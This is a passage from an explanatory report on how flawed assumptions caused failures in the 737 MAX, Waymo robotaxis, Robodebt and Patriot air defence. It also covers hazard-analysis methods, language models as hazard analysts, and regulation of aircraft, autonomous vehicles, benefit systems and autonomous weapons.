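After deployment, the operator of a fleet can watch for events that would have been accidents if one more thing had gone wrong. To do this, engineers pick a precursor for each important assumption, estimate how often it should occur and investigate when it occurs more often. If the MAX's designers expected one false sensor reading in 100,000 hours, they should expect two in 200,000 hours. Eight would be very hard to put down to chance, with a probability of about one in 900. (These figures are again illustrative.)

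How much warning a fleet gives depends on how good its operators are. If crews fail with probability *q*, the average number of survived events before the first crash is:

(1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

If the probability *q* that a malfunction causes an accident is 1 in 1,000, there are on average 999 near misses for each accident, but if *q* is 1 in 2, there is only one. On the MAX, one Lion Air crew survived an MCAS malfunction, and the same aircraft crashed the next morning. Near-miss reporting therefore gives the least warning about the designs whose malfunctions are most likely to cause accidents, and a company that relies on it has to react to the first report.

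The first report of a flaw also has to reach someone who can recognise the problem. The Lion Air captain's written entry was incomplete. A data unit on a Qantas aircraft set off false stall warnings two years before it caused any injuries. Uber knew that 18 drivers had used their phones, but treated this only as a disciplinary matter, although it was also evidence against the company's assumption that drivers would watch the road.

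### Assumption registers and safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular surroundings. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence, such as a test or a calculation. An assumption register lists the things the argument takes for granted. Each entry should have supporting evidence, a sign that would show the assumption has failed, and a person who must act on that sign. For the original MCAS, part of the register might have looked like this:

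| Assumption | Evidence it needed | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots respond within about three seconds | Tests on airline crews with all the alarms sounding | Any crew that takes longer |
| False angle readings are rare | Sensor faults per flight hour in service | More faults than expected |
| MCAS moves the stabiliser by at most 0.6° | The current design | Any proposal to raise the limit |
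| Pilots recognise the fault as a runaway stabiliser | Tests on pilots who have not heard of MCAS | A crew that tries another checklist first |

Two of these signs, the test pilot's slow response and the increase to 2.5°, appeared before certification. A register would have linked the increase to everything that relied on the old figure, including the decision to leave MCAS out of the manual.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues store STPA results as program code that links each scenario to an unsafe command, a hazard and a loss. These links, which are easy to lose in ordinary documents, let engineers trace a software component back to the reason for it.

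People may not act on an assumption even after it is written down, as when Boeing kept its ten-second result on file for years. People who write a safety case also want it to succeed, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour. One remedy is to have someone else challenge it. Raeisdanaei and colleagues mention researchers who use language models to generate counter-arguments to each claim.

### Checks for learned components

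The methods so far depend on someone being able to state what a component should do. Engineers cannot inspect the rules of a machine-learning component, such as a camera system that recognises pedestrians, for gaps. They can test it separately in each kind of situation, such as night, rain or people pushing bicycles, because a good average can hide a bad result in one of them. They can also add a simpler monitor that limits the commands the component can give.

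Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs unlike anything in the training examples. In a basic version, engineers summarise each training example as a set of numbers and record the average and the spread. The detector then measures how far each new input lies from that average, in units of the spread. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system stops relying on the trained component and slows down, hands over control or seeks a minimal risk condition.

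Setting the threshold involves the same trade-off as Uber's braking. If the detector flags 1% of ordinary images and the camera takes 25 a second, it will raise a false alarm every four seconds on average. Requiring five flagged images in a row removes most of these and takes only a fifth of a second. But successive images look alike, so a harmless oddity such as a carnival float will still keep setting off the detector while it is in view.

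The detector also misses errors that look normal. The faulty sensors in the two MCAS crashes illustrate this, although MCAS was not a learned system. The sensor on Ethiopian 302 read 74.5°, far outside anything an airliner meets in flight, and a simple check would have caught it. The Lion Air sensor read only about 20° too high, so its readings could have passed for those of an aircraft close to a stall. Catching that error required comparing the readings with another source, such as the second sensor.

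### Language models as hazard analysts

Hazard analysis is slow and repetitive, so engineers have tried using language models for parts of it. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which at most about half of the output was correct. They trust models more to identify what can go wrong than to make judgements such as whether a driver could keep control.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports that caution with a larger test of nine models. The test used cases from a set of 3,000 that certified engineers had analysed for the car industry, all involving a car that accelerates without a command. For each case, the models described the hazard and then rated its severity, how often the situation arises and whether people could avoid harm. A standard table turns these ratings into a safety level.

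The models almost always identified who was at risk. They did much worse at describing how the accident would unfold, scoring at best 0.2 out of 1 for agreement with the engineers' account. The best score for the safety level was 0.261, on a measure where 1 is perfect and rare and common levels count equally. The best score for controllability, the rating for whether people could avoid harm, was lower still at 0.216. A crude rule based on whether a driver was present and the distance to the other road user did better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

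Asking the models to write out their reasoning first often made their assessments worse. The share of real hazards that they dismissed as needing no special safety level rose from 15% to 41%. The models were also sometimes too cautious. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing from 40 km/h. The engineers judged this easy to control, but the model gave it the worst controllability rating. Newer models may do better, but Boeing also misjudged controllability, so it is a poor judgement to delegate without a check.

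In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to their own language-model tool. They list ways such tools fail, including citing safety standards that do not exist, writing requirements too vague to test and leaving no record of which model produced what. Their software creates a blank entry for each way each command can be unsafe, and the model must fill it in or explain why it does not apply. This stops the model from skipping a question. But the model also draws up the list of controllers and commands, and anything it omits gets no entries.

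When the tool analysed its own design, the results depended heavily on the model. A stronger pair of models recovered all eight principles that Tetteh and colleagues had set for governing the tool, while a weaker pair recovered three. An early version of the tool also reported total disagreement between models because they used different names for the same controllers.

An engineer who reviews a model's draft may also stop looking for hazards the draft left out. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes four ways in which AI-generated drafts could weaken the reviewer's own reasoning and argues that they compound one another. It also asks whether managers who see a draft appear in minutes will still give engineers time to think. The experiments on automation bias make the effect on reviewers plausible, and they suggest that engineers should write their own list of hazards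 before they see the model's.

STPA can also be applied to AI itself. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI developers state in their safety frameworks which hazard analysis they use. Developers that don't use one could start by having one or two people analyse a single threat. Someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks, according to the paper.

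### The Tornado shootdown and hindsight bias

Investigators can use the same ideas after an accident. McCarthy applied CAST, Leveson's nine-step version for accidents, to the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. The analyst first identifies the hazard and the rules meant to prevent it, then examines the chain of command, the events and the physical equipment. Next, the analyst moves up the chain of command, asking why each level allowed the problem below it, then considers communication and changes over time, and makes recommendations.

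McCarthy found a false or untested belief at most levels:

| Level | Belief | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado crew | Their IFF was working | It had probably lost power without a cockpit warning |
| Patriot crew | Mode 4 IFF was enough to identify friendly aircraft | It was their only source, and it failed |
| Patriot battalion | The battery could safely work alone (McCarthy's inference) | It had no outside information about aircraft |
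| RAF air wing | A ground check of Mode 4 was enough | Nobody had checked the other modes |
| Combined headquarters | Ground checks kept IFF reliable | No policy required checks in flight |

The most useful finding is that three safeguards all depended on the missing data link to battalion headquarters, whose equipment was still on its way from the US. The link normally carried the Mode 1 codes, identifications from other radars and instructions for narrowing the missile criteria to the local threat. A fault tree that treated these safeguards as independent would have badly underestimated the risk.

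McCarthy recommends that batteries work alone only under strict conditions, and that someone other than the ground crew verify the IFF codes. A crew that checks a radio against the list it has just loaded will not notice that the list is wrong. The thesis relies mainly on the published British and American summaries, so it reorganises known evidence and leaves some questions open, including why liaison officers at the air and land headquarters failed to coordinate them.

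This kind of analysis is prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. The MCAS derivation earlier in this section took five lines because the accident reports had already shown where to look. In 2015, that chain of reasoning would have been one of hundreds to check. CAST tries to correct for this bias by having the analyst record what each person did and did not know, and why their decision made sense to them.

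Written records from before the failure are a better safeguard against hindsight bias. A Boeing engineer asked about the single sensor in December 2015, and Australian government lawyers questioned income averaging in 2014, so criticism of those decisions does not depend on hindsight. The A330's designers had no comparable warning about repeated spikes.

Even written warnings can mislead, because investigators look for the ones that came true. If engineers on a hypothetical large programme raise 500 concerns and five prove serious, the email warning of the crash is one of 500. A fairer test is how much work it would have taken to check that concern at the time. Checking the single sensor would have taken only a two-branch fault tree and a few simulator sessions with the alarms switched on.

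## What changed in the rules for aircraft, road vehicles and benefit decisions

Methods for finding flawed assumptions help only if someone has to use them, and that depends largely on the rules. Since the failures described earlier, legislators and regulators have changed the rules for aircraft, road vehicles and benefit decisions, with mixed results.

### Aircraft: who checks the assumption about pilots

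In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in response to the two 737 MAX crashes. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and stop an unwanted MCAS activation, and FAA officials never had complete information about the system. The Act therefore changes what manufacturers must tell the FAA and what the FAA must check itself.

Aircraft manufacturers must now disclose any system that can move the controls or change the flight path without a crew command, and how it can fail. The FAA often delegates its checks to the manufacturer's own employees. In 2015, one of those employees asked about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. The FAA can now delegate checks of critical design features only after it has validated the design's assumptions about people. Congress also told the FAA to require manufacturers to use realistic pilot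 response times when they assess significant changes to an airliner.

Another part of the Act barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless their alerting systems helped crews decide which problem to address first. Congress exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which did not meet that standard and which Boeing was still trying to certify. In return, Boeing had to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stall warning, and eventually fit both to the MAX aircraft already flying.

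The FAA's 2024 rule on system safety assessments, in force since that September, deals with hidden failures, such as a broken backup that nobody notices until the main system fails. It covers cases where two failures together would destroy the aircraft and one could stay hidden for more than one flight. In those cases, the probability that the hidden failure is already present must be no more than one in 1,000, and the other failure must occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The overall limit of one in a billion still applies.

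The rule still lets manufacturers assume a competent crew in their safety assessments. A design like the original MCAS could therefore pass again if the FAA accepted the same assumption about pilots, though the FAA would now have to examine that assumption first.

In 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to develop robust methods for validating assumptions about pilots, but how to validate them remains vague. The guidance published with the 2024 rule mentions simulator tests without saying how many crews to test or how many may fail.

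The best evidence that closer checking works comes from the MAX. The review after the crashes found a separate fault in the flight control computers. It also led to an independent final check in the sensor's repair manual, to catch miscalibration like that on Lion Air 610. According to the FAA, the review took more than 22 months and 60,000 staff hours. But the reviewers already knew from two accidents where to look. Certifying a new airliner takes years, so it is too early to tell from accident records whether the Act and the 2024 rule help reviewers find flaws that nobody suspects.

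### Standards for cars that drive themselves

American law does not require federal approval before a company sells a car or runs a robotaxi. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards, which barely cover how software drives. NHTSA can order a recall if a safety defect appears.

ISO 21448, one of two voluntary standards that go further, is the source of the term "functional insufficiency". It is meant to correct the assumption that a car is safe if all its parts work. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they know about them and whether the car handles them safely. They redesign the car for the known hazards, then test and simulate to find unknown ones. Applying this process to Uber's test car would probably have led engineers to consider people who cross away from a crosswalk.

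Koopman, the engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, led the drafting of UL 4600, which the American standards body UL published in 2020. To comply, a company must write a safety case that supports each claim with evidence, have an independent assessor examine the argument and keep measuring whether its assumptions hold in service. But the standard sets no maximum crash rate, so two companies can comply while accepting very different risks. Companies seldom publish their safety cases in full, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether either standard prevents crashes.

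Many countries in Europe and Asia do require approval first, under regulations negotiated at the United Nations. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane while the driver does something else. After such a car signals the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. Roughly one driver in a hundred needs longer than that, according to the curve fitted earlier to about 300 takeovers. The car is safe with these drivers only if it can stop without them, so the regulation requires that ability.

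A broader UN regulation would cover cars with no driver and require a safety case, tests, and reports on the cars once they are in use. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. New UN regulations take effect at least six months after the UN notifies its members, so this one could not yet apply in early December 2026.

### Waymo and the school buses

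The American recall system has been thoroughly tested by Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs robotaxis in 15 US cities. Texas requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and to stay stopped, but in the autumn of 2025 Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on.

The company explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software was designed to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car forward while the stop arm was still out.

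| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known violation from this flaw |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates the software in all 3,067 affected cars |
| 1 December | Another violation in Austin, according to the school district |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after a remote agent's wrong answer |
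| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

Some of the responses were quick. NHTSA acted 25 days after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. Nobody was hurt. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) cites a single media report, but NHTSA reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before. Waymo had a fix in every car 56 days after the first known violation.

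The recall changed nothing on the road, because Waymo had finished the update three weeks earlier. By the time of the recall, there was already reason to doubt that the update had worked. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the Austin school district said the violation on 1 December showed that the changes "did not resolve the issue". The district also said that Waymo had refused to stop operating around schools. In November, Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, had asked the company about such a halt.

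NHTSA opened its query into 2,895 cars almost a year after the fix. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total is confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

"Most" tells us less than it seems to. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update. If NHTSA counted incidents up to the day it opened the query, the later period lasted almost 51 weeks, perhaps 36 of them in term time. An even split would then mean that the weekly rate had fallen by three-quarters:

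(1/2 ÷ 36) ÷ (1/2 ÷ 9) = 1/4

The weekly rate would have stayed the same only if four-fifths of the incidents had come after the fix. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that the Austin district had documented 19 violations by late November 2025 and about two dozen by early January. The fix may therefore have helped a good deal, but it did not stop the violations.

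Waymo replied to the query that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Its chief safety officer had said in January that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Both statements may be true, but citations are a poor measure of violations. Waymo found the first known violation through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation for it. The months since March also include the summer holidays. Violations per thousand stopped school buses its cars meet would be a better measure, which Waymo could calculate from its own records.

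### A remote agent's wrong answer

The violation on 12 January had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin, then sent the company's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars driven by people also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

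This was in-the-loop control because the car waited for an agent's answer, which the Cruise car did not do before it dragged a pedestrian. However, a single wrong answer could set the car moving. A wrong "no" is far more dangerous than a wrong "yes", because it sends the car past children instead of keeping it behind a harmless bus for a minute. A designer could reduce this risk by requiring a second agent to confirm every "no", or by keeping the car still while its cameras detect flashing red lights.

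Fixing how the software ranked priority vehicles could not have prevented this violation. The NTSB's preliminary report does not state why the agent answered "No" or whether remote staff contributed to the other incidents. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Regulators know little about remote assistance in general. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office sent 14 questions to seven companies, asking among other things how often remote staff intervene, what qualifications they have and how long the connection takes. Anyone judging whether remote staff can do what a design assumes would need this information.

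### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each series of incidents, then recalled 3,871 cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the incidents to software that did not recognise the zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June with new software and more help from remote staff.

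*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrections. Waymo then withdrew its cars from freeways nationwide and filed a recall of all 4,488 cars on 19 November. It was still working on a remedy.

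Waymo filed another recall that day, after a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The software presumably then stopped applying the officer's last instruction. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

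The school-bus flaw and part of the earlier freeway flaw were mistakes in ranking goals. The software put keeping out of a school bus's way above staying still, and avoiding freeway hazards above keeping out of a construction zone. Waymo corrected each ranking after its cars had acted on it. An analyst could instead compare every pair of goals beforehand and decide which should take priority. Twenty goals make 190 pairs, which is a manageable number, although the right priority may depend on the situation.

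### Benefit decisions in Australia and Europe

Australia's most direct remedy for Robodebt came before the Royal Commission reported. Since December 2020, people on benefits have declared their pay when they receive it, and the agency can show them figures from their employers' payroll software to check. The agency no longer has to guess fortnightly earnings by assuming that annual income was spread evenly. Using actual pay figures is safer than asking recipients or staff to catch the errors that assumption caused.

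In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle. A new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024, with an appeals panel for important questions. The old tribunal had never resolved one such question, about averaging, in a way that applied to everyone.

The commission also recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government began consulting on a framework in late 2024. A narrower duty starts on 10 December 2026, when agencies and many companies must disclose in their privacy policies that they use computer programs for decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty covers any program, however simple. People could not have learned from such a general notice that the agency was dividing annual pay by 26.

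The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI systems that public bodies use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them, and must help that person stay aware of automation bias. The public body using the system must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

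These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027. Even on the original date, they would have applied for only four months, too short to show results. Authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply.

The Act has two weaknesses as a defence against another Robodebt. Its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so income averaging would probably fall outside it. The human oversight it requires also does not guarantee accuracy, as Michigan's fraud findings showed. A supervisor needs the payslips and the time to read them, which Australia's compliance officers once had.

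### Approval before use or repair after harm

Regulators can examine a system before anyone uses it, as the FAA does, or let companies deploy it and require repairs when something goes wrong, as NHTSA does. The harm done before a repair depends on how often the flaw causes harm, how much people use the system and how long an effective repair takes:

harm before repair = harm per mile × miles per week × weeks until repair

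Cruise's higher estimate for its collision flaw was one crash with a risk of serious injury every 10 million miles. At that rate, a similar flaw in a fleet driving two million miles a week would cause 1.6 such crashes in the eight weeks that Waymo took to update its cars, and eight in a fleet five times as large. The same repair time is therefore less acceptable for a larger fleet, and repairs take longer when a fix only partly works.

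The case for requiring approval before use is strongest when a single failure can kill hundreds of people, because waiting for the first failure is indefensible. Approval also puts the burden of proof on the company. It also suits benefit systems, because the people they harm often cannot see the error. Checking Robodebt's averaging rule beforehand would have cost very little compared with four years of false debts.

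But approval is only as reliable as the information it is based on. The FAA certified the original MAX, and an Australian Cabinet committee approved Robodebt on the basis of a misleading proposal. Approval can also delay repairs as well as new flaws. A 22-month review of each Waymo update would have delayed both the September release and the November fix. Delay also reduces safety if the new system is safer than what it replaces. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and if that figure is even close to right, keeping them off the road would lead to more injuries.

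Repairing a system after deployment is quick and lets the company learn from situations that no test would have included. It works best when early incidents are frequent, visible and harmless, as the school-bus violations mostly were. But a company tends to fix only the cause it has found, and the cars keep running while the regulator works out whether others remain.

California combines the two approaches by requiring a permit that it can restrict at any time. The DMV used this power eight days before Waymo filed its freeway recall, and the restriction stays until the company corrects the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Under the federal school-bus recall, by contrast, Waymo's cars kept driving past schools while NHTSA tried to find out whether the fix had worked. The permit meant that Waymo, not the regulator, had to show that the cars were ready to go back, although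 it did not prevent the first incursions into construction zones.

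## What the cases mean for the safety of autonomous weapons

California could order Waymo's cars off its freeways, but nobody outside the armed forces licenses a weapon. Militaries test and approve their own systems and usually investigate their own accidents, so the safety of an autonomous weapon depends heavily on the rules a government sets for itself. The United States has published more of its rules than most countries have.

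### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person can override it, so the definition covers Patriot in automatic mode. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find, track and rank potential targets.

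The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Nor does it require a "human in the loop", a phrase that had never appeared in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without defining "appropriate". Its other demands on both kinds of weapon are more concrete:

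- Tests must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and test again after software changes.
- The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its operators intended. Otherwise it must stop or ask for more input.
- The display must show trained operators the state of the system, what they have to do and what the system will do by itself.
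- Training must cover the system's limitations in realistic conditions.

None of these demands includes a numerical limit. The directive calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", whereas the FAA limits catastrophic failures in airliners to about one per billion flight hours.

Three top officials must also review and approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A substantial change in the algorithms, mission or surroundings requires a new review. Boeing quadrupled the authority of MCAS without updating all the documents that described it. A similar rule would probably have forced somebody to review the change.

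The review has two large gaps. It exempts weapons that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or mass attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment, such as missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) considers a significant loophole.

It is hard to tell how often the review has mattered. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The outlet inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the Pentagon had granted waivers. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department still has disclosed little about which weapons the process covers.

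### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of military AI and for systems that are reliable, robust and controllable. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text is the version to compare with past accidents.

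The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as continuing to perform in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. The program that classified the Tornado as a missile followed its criteria, so it may have been reliable in this sense, but it was not robust because the criteria did not suit the war in Iraq.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the pace. In a letter to the defense secretary, he warned that an update with weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm. He also asked how the new version would deal with software that recommends targets.

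Congress may write some of the safeguards into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would make the existing review process a legal requirement and require a way for operators to stop a weapon or control it manually. It would also require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Such records would have been valuable to the Patriot investigators. But the Pentagon's operational test office would have to confirm that the weapons work in realistic conditions, and the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

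For written rules to work, people also have to follow them. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included weapons that recognise targets.

Suppliers are unlikely to fill the gap with their own limits. Under the memorandum, agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on. Earlier in the year, the AI company Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

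### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States never ratified it, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever the military buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

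Article 36 does not prescribe a method or require states to publish the result, and no outside body checks the reviews. The reviews are also narrower than a safety engineer's assessment would be. The law of war protects civilians, as well as fighters who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight, but it does little to protect a military's own aircrews from its own missiles. A lawyer could therefore have correctly approved the Patriot system that killed the Tornado's crew.

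A legal review of an autonomous weapon is more useful when the possible victim is an airliner, because a weapon that cannot distinguish civilian from military aircraft in its expected surroundings may be unlawful to use there. To judge that, the lawyer needs test data on how often the weapon confuses the two and in what conditions, so the review can be no more reliable than that data.

### Patriot measured against the directive

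The directive did not exist in 2003, but its requirements can still be compared with what went wrong in the two Patriot shootdowns. This comparison assumes that Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is correct.

| Problem in 2003 | Closest demand in the directive | Would it probably have exposed the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| The computer mistook aircraft for missiles | Realistic testing | Yes, and tests before the war already had |
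| Crews had not learned to expect such mistakes | Training in the system's limitations | Yes |
| A commander readied the launchers without realising that they would fire | A display that shows what the system will do next | Yes, if the test included that order |
| Radars working close together created a false track | A search for unanticipated behaviour | Only in a test with several batteries |
| The missile's seeker found an aircraft when its supposed target did not exist | Engagements that stay within the operators' intentions | Perhaps |
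| A system built for heavy missile attacks worked among thousands of friendly flights | Monitoring for changes that call for new tests | Yes, if someone acted before the invasion |
| The battery lacked IFF codes and a link to headquarters | Testing that allows for poor communications | Partly |
| The Tornado's transponder was silent and its crew did not know | None | No |

The clearest improvements concern the crew, whose ability to correct Patriot's mistakes nobody had tested. For weapons that go through the senior review, the directive requires the military to demonstrate before fielding that training and displays let people exercise judgement. Other weapons must also have suitable training and displays, but senior officials do not make that final check.

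Patriot would probably have been exempt from the senior review, because it defends troops and bases against missiles under an operator's supervision. That review includes the explicit check on risks to non-targets, so the exemption removes the check that mattered most in 2003, when friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The exemption is based on the assumption that supervised defensive weapons are safer than other autonomous weapons, and both shootdowns are evidence against it.

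The silent transponder shows another limit of the directive, which governs the weapon. The Tornado's safety also depended on equipment in the British aircraft, an American codebook and a radio link that had not arrived. To find these dependencies, a review of one weapon would also have to cover the headquarters that coordinated air and land forces, as McCarthy's analysis did.

A duty to test also does not guarantee that anyone will act on the results, as Patriot's pre-war tests showed. The directive leaves officials to decide how much confidence is "sufficient", and they may be under pressure to field a weapon that troops urgently need.

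### Human control, certification and operational risk

Researchers have drawn conflicting lessons from these accidents. The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that decades of automation in air defence have made human control increasingly meaningless. They say meaningful control requires operators to understand how the system chooses targets, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's output. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three because it was poorly trained and had almost no outside information and little time.

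Bode and Watts also worry about the precedent set by automated air defences, which governments have used for so long that a supervisor with little real influence has come to seem acceptable. The exemption in Directive 3000.09 fits this pattern, since it treats supervised air defence as a familiar case that needs less scrutiny.

Their argument fits the Vincennes case less well. Captain Rogers had real control over the decision to fire. He could question his crew and had already held fire once, but the reports that reached him were false.

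In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that "meaningful human control" is too vague a standard and that people under stress often make poor decisions. She proposes meaningful human certification instead. Before using an autonomous weapon, a military would have to prove through rigorous testing that the weapon does the job better than people.

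This would replace an unreliable safeguard with evidence, but the evidence is hard to get. To show with 95% confidence that a new system does better than Patriot's one mistake in about 20,000 sorties, testers would need about three times as many realistic flights without a mistake:

3 × 20,000 = 60,000 flights

Testers would need 1.35 million flights to demonstrate a rate of one mistaken shootdown in 450,000 flights, which would have been low enough to keep mistakes to about 1% of engagements in Iraq. That is 33 times the number of flights in the whole thirty-day campaign. Testers can learn faster by counting wrong classifications, which are more common than shootdowns, but then they have to estimate how many of those the crew would catch, which again relies on the untested assumption about operators.

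Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original directive, concentrates on how far an error can spread. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he argues that complex systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody predicted, so designers should limit the damage a weapon can do before a person stops it. Roughly:

mistaken shots = shots per minute × minutes until someone intervenes × systems with the same flaw

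Suppose that a battery can fire every ten seconds and its crew takes a minute to recognise a mistake and stop it. One battery fires six times. Twenty batteries with the same software, in the same conditions, fire 120 times. (The figures are invented.) If a person has to approve each shot, and wrongly does so half the time, the chance of six mistaken shots in a row from one battery is only:

(1/2)⁶ = 1 in 64

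This calculation assumes that people judge each shot afresh. On the Gettysburg, people approved both shots within about a minute because they still believed that the returning jets were missiles. Requiring approval interrupts a runaway machine, but it helps much less when the people approving are mistaken. Scharre's argument is still the strongest reason to require a person's approval before each further shot, since the pause at least gives somebody outside the crew time to object.

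Others hope that automation will reduce mistakes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine could hold fire longer than a frightened soldier, because it has no need to protect itself. The Vincennes case offers some support, since the ship's computer tracked the airliner's climb correctly while a stressed operator reported that it was descending.

The Aegis case is evidence for letting computers measure and display altitude. It does not show that the computer should have controlled the decision to fire, because Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter. Patriot did classify aircraft, but incorrectly. Whether automation helps depends on which step a military automates and how well the software does it, so a general comparison between people and machines is of little use.

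### Civil safety methods against an enemy

Some engineering methods used for airliners and cars transfer to weapons better than others. Hazard analysis transfers well, as the use of STPA's companion method on the Tornado case suggests. An analyst can ask what happens if a command to fire comes too early, or if the display is out of date, without knowing anything about the enemy. Registers of assumptions and simulator tests with realistic crews and alarms also transfer.

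Failure rates are much harder to carry over. A car's software may misread a certain road sign, but nobody can place that sign in front of every car in the country. An enemy who discovers a weapon's blind spot will use it as often as possible. Suppose that a flaw would appear by chance in one engagement in a million, and that there is a 1% chance that the enemy finds it and can then trigger it at will. The probability of failure in a given engagement is then about:

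0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1%

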